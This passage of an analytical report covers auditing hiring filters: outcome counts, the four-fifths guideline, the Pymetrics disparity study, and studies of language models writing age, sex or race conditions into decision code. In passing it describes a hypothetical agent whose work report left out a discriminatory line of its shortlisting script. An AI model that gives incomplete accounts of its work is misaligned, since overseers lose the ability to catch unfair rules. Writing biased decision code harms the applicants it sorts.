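Lavingia acknowledged mistakes, partly blamed a lack of time and proper tools, and said he would never recommend that anyone simply run his code and act on its output. He said staff had later corrected the wrong values, and that no contract ended without human review. The department also said its employees reviewed contracts several times before any decision. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had cancelled, though this doesn't prove that the script caused the cancellations.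 Two senators then asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

The case has evidence for both sides. ProPublica's reporters got the code from a source, on an SD card, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. Lavingia had also published a version on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in late March, more than two months before the June report that ProPublica describes as the first detailed examination of his work. On the other hand, department employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decision to end a contract, so the human part of the process was harder to inspect than the script. The script was also used to assess contracts, not people, so the experts were looking for bad criteria in general rather than discrimination.

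### A failure of practice

Supporters of written rules can reply that nobody hid line 7. The officer could have opened the file, or asked a colleague who knows Python to take five minutes to read it. On this view, the problem is the practice of leaving code unread, which an organisation can correct without giving up scripts.

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to monitor what people no longer read. A blogger responding to Anthropic's guide asked why agents should immediately run the tools they write, when new tools could be reviewed first and agents could freely use the approved ones. In the survey of 203 developers, half already required additional human review for high-risk changes. A script that decides who gets an interview is surely high-risk, even if it is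 only 15 lines long.

One of Anthropic's figures supports the reply. Users who approve 97% of requests to run a command reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since a plan is more likely to need changes than a routine command. But people evidently do object when they see a proposal in ordinary language before the work starts. If the agent had told the officer that it intended to require graduation in 2012 or later, the officer could have said no. For that to happen, the plan would have to mention line 4, which the agent's work report left out.

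The reply is incomplete, though, because better review won't change what a model writes, and it depends on the attention of people who turned to an agent to save time. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command on the screen, and most still approved it. The officer asked for a shortlist and may not know there is a script to read. Review can work here only if the agent waits while someone who understands both Python and hiring reads the code, which would use up some of the time the officer hoped to save.

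## The view that only the results for each group matter

An auditor can also check a script without reading it, by counting who gets through. If the clerk's script keeps 16% of the men and 6% of the women, women have a much worse chance of an interview, even if every line of the code looks reasonable. On this view, a filter's fairness depends on what happens to the people it sorts, and it matters little whether its criteria are visible in the code.

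Counting catches proxies that nobody has thought of. A reader has to know something about career breaks to be suspicious of line 8, but a count will show whether that line removes a larger share of the women than of the men. The auditor needs to know only who applied, which group each person belongs to and whom the script kept, so she can audit a supplier that refuses to show its program or an agent that has already deleted its script.

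The approach also matches disparate-impact law, which concerns a rule's effect rather than its purpose. The law can therefore apply to a six-month limit that nobody at the company chose.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants are women and 600 are men, and the company knows this from a monitoring form that the agent never received. The script keeps 24 of the women and 96 of the men. A group's selection rate is the share of its members that the filter keeps, so the rate is 6% for women and 16% for men. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which for women is 6/16 = 0.375. At the men's rate, 64 women would have reached the shortlist, 40 more than did.

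A two-proportion test shows whether chance could easily explain such a gap. It divides the difference between the two rates by the typical difference that would arise if sex had no bearing on the result:

```
overall rate = (24 + 96) / (400 + 600) = 0.12
z = (0.16 - 0.06) / √(0.12 × 0.88 × (1/400 + 1/600)) ≈ 4.8
```

The typical difference due to chance, called the standard error, is about two percentage points. The actual difference is 4.8 times as large, and this ratio is called z. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. It would produce a z of 4.8 or more about twice in a million. Chance here affects only who applied, since the script would keep the same 120 people every time.

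The American benchmark for the ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of "adverse impact", an unequal effect large enough to need investigating. With 96 men on the shortlist, the script would have had to keep 52 women to reach 0.8. A lower ratio doesn't by itself prove that the employer broke the law.

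The guideline may soon lose its official standing. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October the EEOC sent the White House's regulatory office a final rule to withdraw the interpretive parts of its version, which probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. The EEOC planned for the change to take effect in January 2027. Liability for disparate impact comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so withdrawing the guidelines wouldn't by itself end it. The Justice Department argued in a June 2026 opinion that the Constitution doesn't allow liability for unequal effects alone, but this is the executive's position and binds no court. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026) predicts that the EEOC will keep leaving disparate-impact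 claims to private lawsuits, at least over criminal records. An auditor can still use 0.8 as a rule of thumb even if the guideline is withdrawn.

### The same ratio with 40 applicants

Now suppose that only 40 people apply, 16 women and 24 men, and the script keeps one woman and four men. The selection rates are 6.25% and 16.7%, so the impact ratio is again 0.375, but z is only about 1.0. A random draw of five of the 40 applicants would include at most one woman 32% of the time. If one place had gone to a woman instead of a man, both rates would have been 12.5% and the ratio would have been 1.

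The four-fifths guideline is close to useless on a file this small. The only split of five places that satisfies it for both sexes is two women and three men, so a fair lottery would violate it 63% of the time. The significance test, by contrast, tends to miss bias in small files. At the rates in the larger example, z reaches 1.96 only with about 170 applicants, so a script that disadvantages women just as much will usually pass in a file of 40. A low z in a small screen is therefore no evidence that the script is fair.

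This matters because agents make small, one-off screens easy to produce. A company might ask for a shortlist ten times a year, for ten different jobs, and get a new script each time. Combining the ten results would test the company's practice of asking an agent for shortlists, but not the rule in any one script.

Defenders of outcome audits can reply that the auditor should run the small script on a bigger file, such as all the applications for office jobs from the past five years. She still wouldn't have to read the code, but the audit would now require a working copy of it and old records with the same columns.

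### The Pymetrics study

The largest recent audit of this kind covers commercial hiring software. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One supplier, Pymetrics, screened all the applications. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a recommendation. They treated lower scores as rejections, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and employers were unlikely to consider anyone the model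 didn't recommend.

Pymetrics had earlier published an analysis of its pooled results and found no difference between groups large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data. The lowest selection rate among the four main racial groups was 52.5% and the highest was 58.3%, a ratio of 0.90. They then tested each position separately, because American guidelines apply to each job, not to a supplier's whole business. A position showed adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

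| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Anyone who runs hundreds of tests will get some false alarms, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

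The 25.9% includes many people who got a recommendation for one of those 82 positions, so it isn't the share of Black applicants whom the software wrongly rejected. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded, or about 7% of all the applications they made. For Asian applicants the shortfall was 29,320, or just under 4%.

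The researchers explain in an article for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, how pooling can hide such gaps. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the total. In the Pymetrics data, dilution probably mattered more than cancelling. Few positions had large gaps in the other direction, but hundreds had small gaps or none, and these outweigh the 82 when an analyst pools all the positions. Official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to call for the same kind of pooling.

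The study also followed people who applied more than once. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, which is more than independent decisions would produce. That is only about 21 of the 522 people who made exactly ten applications, but the excess appeared at every number of applications the researchers checked. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. However, the study didn't measure how good the applicants were, and a weak candidate would fail repeatedly under any sensible system.

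To find out whether applying more widely would have helped, the researchers had Pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. The same kind of rerun could make an audit of a 40-person screen workable, because the models, like the clerk's script, always give the same answer to the same input.

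Pymetrics had no veto over what the researchers published, although it could ask them to remove confidential information. Its owner, Harver, did not reply publicly when Fortune asked it to comment on the findings, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

*What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes how Pymetrics checked each measurement from its games for effects on different groups, and released its checking tool, audit-AI, as open-source software. Bana told HR Dive that she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice. One possible explanation for the study's results is that the people who applied for a given job differed from those in the data Pymetrics used to check its models, but the study can't confirm or rule this out.

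The study shows that outcome audits can reveal unequal effects but can also mislead. The researchers found the gaps without reading any code, in software that never instructed the models to use race. But the supplier had also audited outcomes and got a reassuring result by grouping them differently. The study doesn't show how often scripts written by agents have unequal effects, because Pymetrics used trained models and the data end in 2022.

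### Missing data and small groups

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. About 60% of the Pymetrics applicants had no race on record, and 52% had no gender on record. Bommasani and colleagues think these gaps made them underestimate the problem, because they couldn't count affected applicants who hadn't stated their race, and some positions had too few answers to test. The gaps could also distort individual ratios if the people who answer differ from those who don't.

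An employer may have a legal reason not to collect the data. iTutorGroup's settlement bars it from asking for birth dates, which makes it harder to count its results by age. The EEOC is considering a proposal to stop requiring employers to keep data that lets them analyse their selection by race, sex and ethnicity. National Law Review warns that, together with other planned changes, this could remove the main federal requirement to collect such data on applicants. Separately, the EEOC (2026) has proposed ending employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their staff.

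The usual answer is a voluntary form that the employer stores apart from the applications, so that neither the officer nor the agent sees it. Sometimes the file already contains enough information to compare groups. If the auditor thought to sort the clerk's applicants by graduation year, she would find that nobody who graduated before 2012 got through.

Dividing applicants by combinations of characteristics soon produces small groups. If 20 of the 400 women are Black and the script treats them like the other women, each has a 6% chance of passing, and all 20 will fail about 29% of the time. The auditor could therefore learn very little from an empty row in her table. Groups become small even in the Pymetrics data, where the researchers could test 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants but only about 660 for adverse impact on Black women. Of those 660 or so positions, 56 failed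 the test.

Defenders can again propose a larger file, or several years of results for the same job and rule. Either would help a company that uses one filter for years, but would do little for a disposable script unless somebody keeps it and runs it again.

### A fair total

Equal selection rates don't guarantee that every rule is fair. Suppose another version of the script rejects 30 of the 400 women because of gaps in their employment, and 45 of the 600 men because they have never worked on a reception desk. All 75 would otherwise have reached the shortlist. Each sex loses 7.5% of its applicants, so if the rest of the script treats women and men alike, the impact ratio is 1. The 30 women still lost an interview because they took a break, and it doesn't help them that some men lost one for another bad reason. Similarly, St George's discriminated against applicants with non-European names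 while admitting more such students than most other London medical schools.

Someone who holds strictly to the view could reply that neither sex is worse off as a group. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can't excuse a discriminatory test by pointing to a fair final result. A better answer is to count the remaining women and men after each step as well as at the end. For the clerk's script, that means recording the counts after lines 4, 7, 8 and 9, which requires someone to open the program and add a few lines. It is also hard to do fairly, because `and` stops at the first test an applicant fails, so someone who fails two tests would count only against the earlier one.

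The ratio can also change with the cut-off. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) had a language model rate job candidates and varied the rating that counted as a pass. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants when only a 5 passed, but worse when a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, so the reversal may be partly noise, but any script that ranks people and keeps the top 120 could behave like this. The obvious reply is to audit the cut-off the employer used, and again if it changes.

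### Which line, and whether the job needs it

The ratio of 0.375 doesn't show which line of the clerk's script removed the women. Line 8 is the most likely cause because of career breaks, but women may also be more likely to have a hyphenated surname, which line 4 rejects. They may also be more likely to apply only for jobs near home, which would help them at line 9. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) makes a related objection about individuals. In one example, a candidate scored 28.1 and failed, but scored 66.3 and passed once the researchers neutralised the fields that stood in for sex, age and race. A figure for a whole group can't identify a person who lost an interview in this way.

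Defenders can accept this and treat the count as a warning. A company that learns that women get through a little over a third as often as men has reason to stop using the shortlist, and its staff can then search the script for the cause. In court, whether this reply works depends on how much a rejected applicant has to prove. Mondaq's *New Stanford Study Reveals Bias In AI Hiring Tools* argues that position-by-position statistics strengthen claims against systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The Justice Department's opinion would require applicants to prove what caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that causes less of it. If judges adopted that reading, an applicant with only the count would have a much weaker case.

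The count also can't show whether a criterion is relevant to the job. A typing test for clerks might produce the same gap as line 8 and be much easier to defend. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the people Pymetrics turned down would have done the work well, or whether a less discriminatory model could have served the employers equally well. The law leaves this question to a later stage, when the employer has to justify the rule, so defenders can say that an outcome audit was never meant to answer it.

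Bana suggests that employers could get some of the evidence by letting a random subset of applicants skip the algorithm and seeing how they fare. The clerk's employer could interview 20 of the 880 rejected applicants, chosen at random, without telling the interviewers which ones they were. If those 20 did about as well as the shortlisted applicants, the company would have good reason to doubt the script's three tests. Twenty interviews would give only a rough answer, and they would cost far more than the script did.

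## How often models write sensitive attributes into decision code

Counting who gets through a filter can reveal an unequal effect, but not whether a model wrote sex or age into the rule. To test for that, researchers have asked models to write thousands of short decision functions and checked each one. In several studies, more than half of a model's functions treated people differently because of a sensitive attribute.

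These figures could mean that models add discriminatory rules unprompted, or that the tests elicit them. A prompt that lists `race` and `gender` among the available fields and asks for a function to sort people comes close to suggesting that the model use them. Huang and colleagues called Liu and colleagues' `find_disgusting_people` prompt unrealistic, and Ling, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Unveiled*, objected that it passed the sensitive attribute directly to the function. In their own later tests, both teams also gave the model the sensitive fields, but less conspicuously.

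### Counting biased programs

Most of these studies report the Code Bias Score that Liu and colleagues used, which is the share of a model's programs that count as biased. Suppose the personnel officer sends the same request ten times and gets ten different scripts. Four have a condition on age and two have a condition on sex, including one script that has both. The score is 4/10 = 40% for age and 2/10 = 20% for sex. The overall score is 5/10 = 50%, because the script with both conditions counts once.

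Someone who asks a model repeatedly is more likely to get biased code at least once than the score for a single run suggests. Huang and colleagues ran each of their 334 tasks five times on each model. GPT-4-turbo, a model from late 2023, scored 52% for age, but 84% of the tasks produced at least one age-biased function in five attempts, and 18% produced one every time. If every task had carried the same risk, about 97% would have produced at least one biased function and only about 4% would have produced one every time. So the model wrote age conditions much more consistently for some tasks than for others, and an average score depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

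A score of 50% in one study can't be compared with 50% in another, because researchers disagree about what makes a program biased. Liu and colleagues counted any program that named a real group. Huang and colleagues ran each function on made-up people who differed in one attribute, and counted it as biased if any pair got different results. Chen, Tang and Storer (*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026) ran each function on a whole dataset, changed one attribute for each person, and counted the function as biased only if more than 10% of the people got a different result.

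Suppose one version of the clerk's script rejects women with an employment gap of more than 24 months and ignores such gaps in men. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants have a gap that long, switching every applicant's sex changes at most 50 results, or 5%. Huang and colleagues would count the script as biased, but Chen and colleagues wouldn't.

Studies also differ in which attributes they count as sensitive. Huang and colleagues include education and occupation, so a function that prefers candidates with a degree counts as biased. Ling and colleagues include education and employment status unless the task needs them. They also leave out programs that don't run, which raises the bias score if those programs would have counted as unbiased.

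Even within one study, the score depends on the settings. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 raised the overall score of CodeLlama 70B from 28.5% to 65.2% but reduced that of Google's codechat-bison from 40.1% to 19.4%. An agent's harness usually fixes the temperature without notifying the user.

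### The earlier benchmarks

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 3,000 tasks about income, employment and health insurance, then removed duplicates, irrelevant tasks and any that explicitly asked for bias. Five models from 2023 wrote functions for the remaining tasks. Depending on the model, 13% to 49% of the functions treated people differently by sex, and 12% to 52% did so by age. No model exceeded 3% for race, but according to the study's description of its datasets, only the income data had a race field, which may have kept that figure down. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, GPT-3.5-turbo's rate for sex ranged from 26% to 45%.

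Ling and colleagues tried to make the sensitive fields less prominent. Their testing system, Solar, presents each of 343 tasks as a half-written program that describes a person using the fields relevant to the task and seven demographic ones. The model must complete a function that returns true or false. The tasks cover university awards, licences, suitable occupations and other matters, and the instructions are neutrally worded. Four models each wrote five programs for every task, and their overall bias scores ranged from 28% for CodeLlama 70B to 61% for GPT-3.5-turbo. In one case, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a function that classified anyone with a journalism degree as suitable to be a journalist unless they were transgender.

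That function is indefensible, but the task behind it also supports the charge that the tasks provoke bias. In the version Rabbi and colleagues print, a person can only have studied journalism or communication, and their communication skill can only be high or very high, so every permitted value of the relevant fields suits a journalist. A model that treats the task as requiring rejections has few criteria left except gender, religion and the other demographic fields. One printed example can't show how many of the 343 tasks have this problem.

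The direction of the bias in Solar's tasks also varied by model. When GPT-3.5-turbo's code used race, its bias was towards Black people, while codechat-bison's was towards white people and CodeLlama's was towards Asian people. Rabbi and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data. But a model could also pick one of the listed values arbitrarily to complete a condition plausibly, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

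Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FairCoder*, used a different measure. They showed 11 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, a fair function that gives a candidate points for relevant qualities. The models then had to write a similar function for a given job, university course or medical treatment, with the sensitive attributes inserted into the list of available fields. The main result is the FairScore:

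```
FairScore = R + E - R × E
```

R is the share of responses that leave the sensitive attribute out. E measures how evenly the remaining responses treat the groups, from 0 if all the points go to one group to 1 if every group gets the same. GPT-4o's FairScore was 0.86, but a hypothetical model that used sex in 80% of its functions, and gave men three times as many points as women in each of them, would score about 0.85 (R = 0.2, E ≈ 0.81). *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reuses these tasks but multiplies the share of unbiased programs by the evenness, which would give the same hypothetical model less than 0.2.

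The pattern across attributes is more informative than the FairScore. Du and colleagues found relatively little bias by sex and race, but more by age in hiring and by parents' income and education in university admissions. Most models favoured applicants whose parents were rich or had a doctorate. Developers have worked on racial and sexual prejudice for years, but much less on prejudice about parents' degrees. The models also did worse when they invented test cases for a function than when they wrote the function itself. When asked for a person at high risk of HIV, they often made up a Black man. An agent that tests its own filter on invented applicants could introduce stereotypes in the same way.

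### When the model chooses the inputs

Chen and colleagues come closest to testing whether the prompt causes the bias. They asked GPT-4o to write functions that judge credit risk, and ran them on the records of 1,000 people in a standard German dataset. One prompt told the model to use all nine fields, including age and sex. Another listed the same fields but told it to choose those it considered essential. They collected 100 functions for each prompt.

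Bias by sex fell from 62% of the functions to 21% when the model could choose which fields to use, so the instruction to use everything caused much of that bias. But 21 functions still gave a different answer for more than a tenth of the people when only sex changed. Bias by age rose from 85% to 94%. Chen and colleagues explain that the fields a model keeps have more influence once it drops others. A change in age often changes the result of a function with four inputs, but it may not when the function adds up points for nine.

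The researchers repeated the test on American census records, where the function had to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and on the records of criminal defendants, where it had to predict reoffending. They also tried two other prompts. One asked the model to name the information it would need before it saw the list of fields. The other explained what a protected attribute is and named the one under test.

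| Data and attribute | Chose from the list | Named its needs first | Told which attribute was protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: sex | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| Income: age | 99% | 93% | 0% |
| Income: sex | 78% | 36% | 0% |
| Income: marital status | 93% | 87% | 0% |
| Income: race | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Income: region | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reoffending: age | 82% | 86% | 0% |
| Reoffending: sex | 74% | 58% | 0% |
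| Reoffending: race | 7% | 80% | 0% |

The zeros for race and region in the income task are evidence against the idea that a model uses a sensitive field just because the prompt offers it. Race was on the same list as age, but GPT-4o either ignored it or gave it almost no influence. Gemini, which Chen and colleagues also tested, did the same. The model that Bui and colleagues tested also ignored most irrelevant columns. These models select which fields to use, so the sensitive fields in their code result partly from that selection and not only from the prompt.

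However, two of these tasks ask for a prediction rather than a decision about what someone deserves. Age and marital status help predict income, so a function that uses them answers the question it was given. The function becomes unfair when someone uses its prediction to decide who gets a loan or an interview. A request to shortlist the strongest applicants is much less clearly a request for prediction, so the 99% figure shouldn't be applied to it.

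Asking the model to think first about what it needs reduced bias by sex, but bias by race in the reoffending task rose from 7% to 80%. That rise is harder to explain, and with 100 functions for each prompt, it is too large to be due to chance. A personnel officer who used the same wording for another task couldn't know which effect to expect. Giving the model web search also had mixed results. It cut bias by marital status in the income task from 93% to 22%, but raised bias by age in the reoffending task from 82% to 100%.

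Naming the protected attribute removed all the measured bias, but the test changed only that attribute and checked whether the function's answer changed. A function that used graduation year instead of age would have passed.

### Reasoning before the code

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could help a model detect an unfair rule, or it could lead the model to rely on a stereotype. Sun and colleagues tested nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on the hiring, admissions and medical tasks from FairCoder. They ran the reasoning models with reasoning on and off, and told the others to think step by step. The prompts didn't mention fairness.

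On average, the share of biased programs fell from 64% without reasoning to 40% with it. In the hiring tasks it fell from 42% to 25%. But the average hides very different results. Three models account for most of the fall:

| Model | Biased without reasoning | Biased with reasoning | Code quality without | Code quality with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 78% | 21% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
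| Qwen3 32B | 56% | 7% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Mean of the other six | 60% | 52% | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The quality score comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style. The three models whose bias fell most also lost the most quality. Sun and colleagues searched the code for lines that give different groups different points, and a broken or half-finished program may contain no such line. Some of the drop in bias could therefore come from code that no longer does its task. Bias changed little in the other six models, and in Qwen3 8B it rose from 60% to 64%.

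Biased reasoning led to biased code much more often than unbiased reasoning did. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased, and its labels agreed with human ones in 82% of a sample of 216. But biased code sometimes followed unbiased reasoning too. One model, asked to write a function to evaluate applicants for a course in teaching computing, reasoned that it should be careful not to disadvantage certain groups. It then wrote a line that gave an extra point to anyone who was male or belonged to a minority. Including minorities may have been a clumsy attempt to be fair, but including men is harder to excuse. A person who had read only the reasoning wouldn't have expected the code to favor either group.

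The researchers also built a tool that detects biased reasoning, has another model rewrite it, and has the first model write its code from the corrected version. On the FairCoder tasks, this reduced the share of biased programs from 56% to 9%, with almost no loss of quality. On 32 tasks from Solar, which involved attributes new to the tool, such as religion and employment status, the share fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%. Much of what the tool learned is probably specific to the attributes in FairCoder.

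### Telling a model to be fair

Asking a model to be fair can make its code more biased. Rabbi and colleagues tested this on the four models and 343 tasks of the Solar study. When they told each model to think step by step and consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness, GPT-3.5-turbo's bias score rose from 60.6% to 72.7%, and codechat-bison's rose from 40.1% to 55.5%. Claude 3 Haiku's score hardly changed, and CodeLlama 70B's improved slightly. When the prompt also described the model as a fair and impartial developer, Claude 3 Haiku's score rose from 36.3% to 48.8%.

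This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that thinking step by step reduced bias. The studies used different models and tasks, and Rabbi and colleagues left out programs that didn't run, so broken code couldn't lower the scores. A model told to consider the condition carefully may also write more conditions, including some on demographic fields. Neither study can show which of these differences matters most.

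Huang and colleagues tried a more specific instruction, which named all six protected attributes and told the model to avoid bias on them. They then compared it with a method that adds feedback. After a model had written a function, their system ran it on pairs of people who differed in one attribute and returned the failures to the model with a request to correct them. The figures give the share of functions with any bias:

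| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid bias | Instruction and test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 CodeChat | 18.0% | 31.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 60.8% | 59.9% | 26.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 42.5% | 35.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 76.1% | 40.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4 | 59.9% | 36.2% | 10.5% |

To follow a general instruction to remove bias, a model first has to recognise the bias in its code, and it usually fails to. When Huang and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-turbo its own age-biased functions, it found the bias in only 19% of them, compared with 39% for sex bias and 12.5% for education bias. With a test report, the model doesn't have to recognise the bias itself. If the report shows that candidates aged 30 and 60 with the same degree and experience got different results, the model only has to find the comparison with age and remove it.

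The final scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same kind of test produced both the feedback and the score, so a model could do well by removing only the bias those tests detect. The original tests included no ages above 65, for example, so a function that treated only people older than that differently could pass. The researchers also checked ten repaired functions by hand and found that three no longer did what the original had done. Even so, the gap between 40.4% and 3.9% for GPT-4-turbo is too large to be only an effect of the scoring, and Ling and colleagues also report that feedback from their tests reduced bias by up to 90%.

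Feedback also worked less well in Chen and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o was given another model's assessment and the share of people whose result changed when one attribute changed. After up to five rounds, bias by sex in the income task fell from 78% to 4%, but bias by age fell only from 99% to 47%. Bias by age fell to 6% with worked examples, whose written reasoning stated that the attribute was protected and should not affect the result. This explicit statement was apparently necessary for age but not for sex.

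### Telling the model what to leave out

Rabbi and colleagues then divided the work among several GPT-3.5-turbo agents. One wrote the requirements, another designed the program, a third wrote the code and a fourth tested it. This arrangement had a bias score of 24.5%, compared with 36.0% for the coding agent alone. When the researchers told every agent to consider fairness and avoid social bias, the score rose to 31.1%.

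They suggest that because all the agents shared responsibility, none of them took it. The evidence that the instruction did harm is weaker than this explanation implies. Each task ran once, and the scores correspond to about 72 biased programs out of 294 and 91 out of 293. Treated as separate samples, these give a z of about 1.8, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96, so it is safer to conclude that the instruction didn't help.

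The agent that wrote the requirements seems to have mattered more. Removing both it and the tester gave a score of 37.0%, compared with 20.8% when only the tester was removed. That rise of 16 points is too large to be chance. The researchers report a smaller rise because the paper's summary treats the 37.0% as the result of removing the requirements agent alone. However, only 62% of the programs ran without the requirements agent, and the score ignores the others. Still, it makes sense that a coding agent uses fewer irrelevant fields when someone has already written down the relevant ones.

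Rabbi and colleagues built their final method on this idea. Before any coding starts, an agent reads the task and sorts the available fields into required and forbidden, forbidding any that the task doesn't clearly require. After the coding agent writes the program, a reviewer checks it against the forbidden list and reports each violation, and a repair agent rewrites the code. Review and repair can happen up to three times, and no one has to run the program.

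The score after three rounds was 16.9%, well below the 31.1% scored by the agents that had all been told to be fair. Rabbi and colleagues' figures suggest that repairing bias late works better than preventing it early, although they conclude the opposite. The coding agent still scored 48.4% when given the list, compared with about 60% for the same model without any of these steps. The review and repair rounds then lowered the score by another 31 points. The list seems to have been most useful as something specific to check the finished code against, much like the test results in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

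After the third round, the percentages correspond to 58 biased programs, 57 of which used employment status. Rabbi and colleagues think the reviewer let these conditions through because employment and income are correlated in the real world, so a rule about employment seemed reasonable. The coding agent probably wrote them for the same reason, and a reviewer built on the same model shared its assumptions. These results come from a single run with an old model.

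The method also needs a task description that states what matters. The personnel officer asked for "the strongest applicants", which doesn't clearly require any of the columns in `applicants.csv`, so the rule, applied strictly, would forbid all of them. In practice an agent would have to guess, and it could easily put recent experience and a short journey to work on the permitted list. The officer could avoid this by writing the list, but would then be doing the part of the work that the request left to the agent.

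### Files without a sensitive field

In all six studies, the models wrote single functions, which the researchers ran on invented people or standard research data, or only examined as text. None of the studies tested an agent that opens a file of real applicants, writes a filter, runs it and reports the result. Most of the models were small or several years old, and even GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models may be more careful with sex and race, which the models in FairCoder already handled better than age or parents' income. There is no good reason to assume the same progress for age, because age bias remained common in the 2026 tests and went away only after fairly explicit guidance.

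The prompts also supplied the sensitive fields, whereas the files an agent gets at work may not contain them. If a company keeps its monitoring form separate, the agent has no `sex` or `race` column to use. A date of birth is more likely to be in the file, and this evidence suggests an agent could well use it. The published rates are best read as estimates of what these models do when a sensitive column is available, and they are of little use for estimating how often one will be available.

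If the sensitive column is missing, the score can fall to zero without the filter being any fairer. Rabbi et al. and Sun et al. both acknowledge that their methods miss proxies, so those methods would find no age bias in line 7 of the clerk's script. To find out how often a model uses a proxy when the sensitive column is missing, researchers would have to give an agent the same applicants with and without the sensitive columns, and count cut-offs on graduation year as well as age.

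## Indirect criteria: stand-in fields, feature selection and dropped records

The clerk's script never reads an applicant's sex, yet it keeps 16% of the men and 6% of the women. Part of that difference comes from line 8, which rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than six months.

### The employment-gap rule

Among the applicants, 200 of the 400 women and 90 of the 600 men have had a gap that long. Line 8 therefore keeps 50% of the women and 85% of the men, so the rule on its own has an impact ratio of 0.50/0.85 ≈ 0.59.

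To see how much of the overall ratio of 0.375 comes from line 8, an auditor can estimate what the script would do without it. The 24 women on the shortlist all come from the 200 without a long gap, so 12% of those women passed the other lines. The 96 men come from the 510 without a long gap, which is 18.8%. If people with long gaps would pass the other lines at the same rates, removing the rule gives:

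```
women kept:   0.12  × 400 = 48
men kept:     0.188 × 600 ≈ 113
impact ratio: (48/400) / (113/600) ≈ 0.64
```

The two ratios multiply to give the original one (0.588 × 0.637 ≈ 0.375). The gap rule lowers the ratio slightly more than the other lines do, but those lines would fail the four-fifths guideline on their own. If a company deleted only line 8, the script would still keep women about two-thirds as often as men.

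The estimate depends on the assumption about people with long gaps, which may be wrong. Older applicants have had more years to take a break, and many of them would fail the graduation test in line 7 anyway. If people with long gaps passed the other lines only half as often as everyone else, the script without line 8 would keep 36 women and about 104 men, and the ratio would rise only to 0.52. The auditor can find the actual ratio by removing line 8 from a copy of the script and running it on the same file.

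A long gap does not reliably indicate an applicant's sex. Women make up 69% of the applicants who have one, so guessing "woman" each time would be wrong for nearly a third of them. The rule still halves the women's chances, because a proxy affects one group more whenever it is more common in that group. It also denies some of the 90 men an interview.

### Deleting the sensitive column

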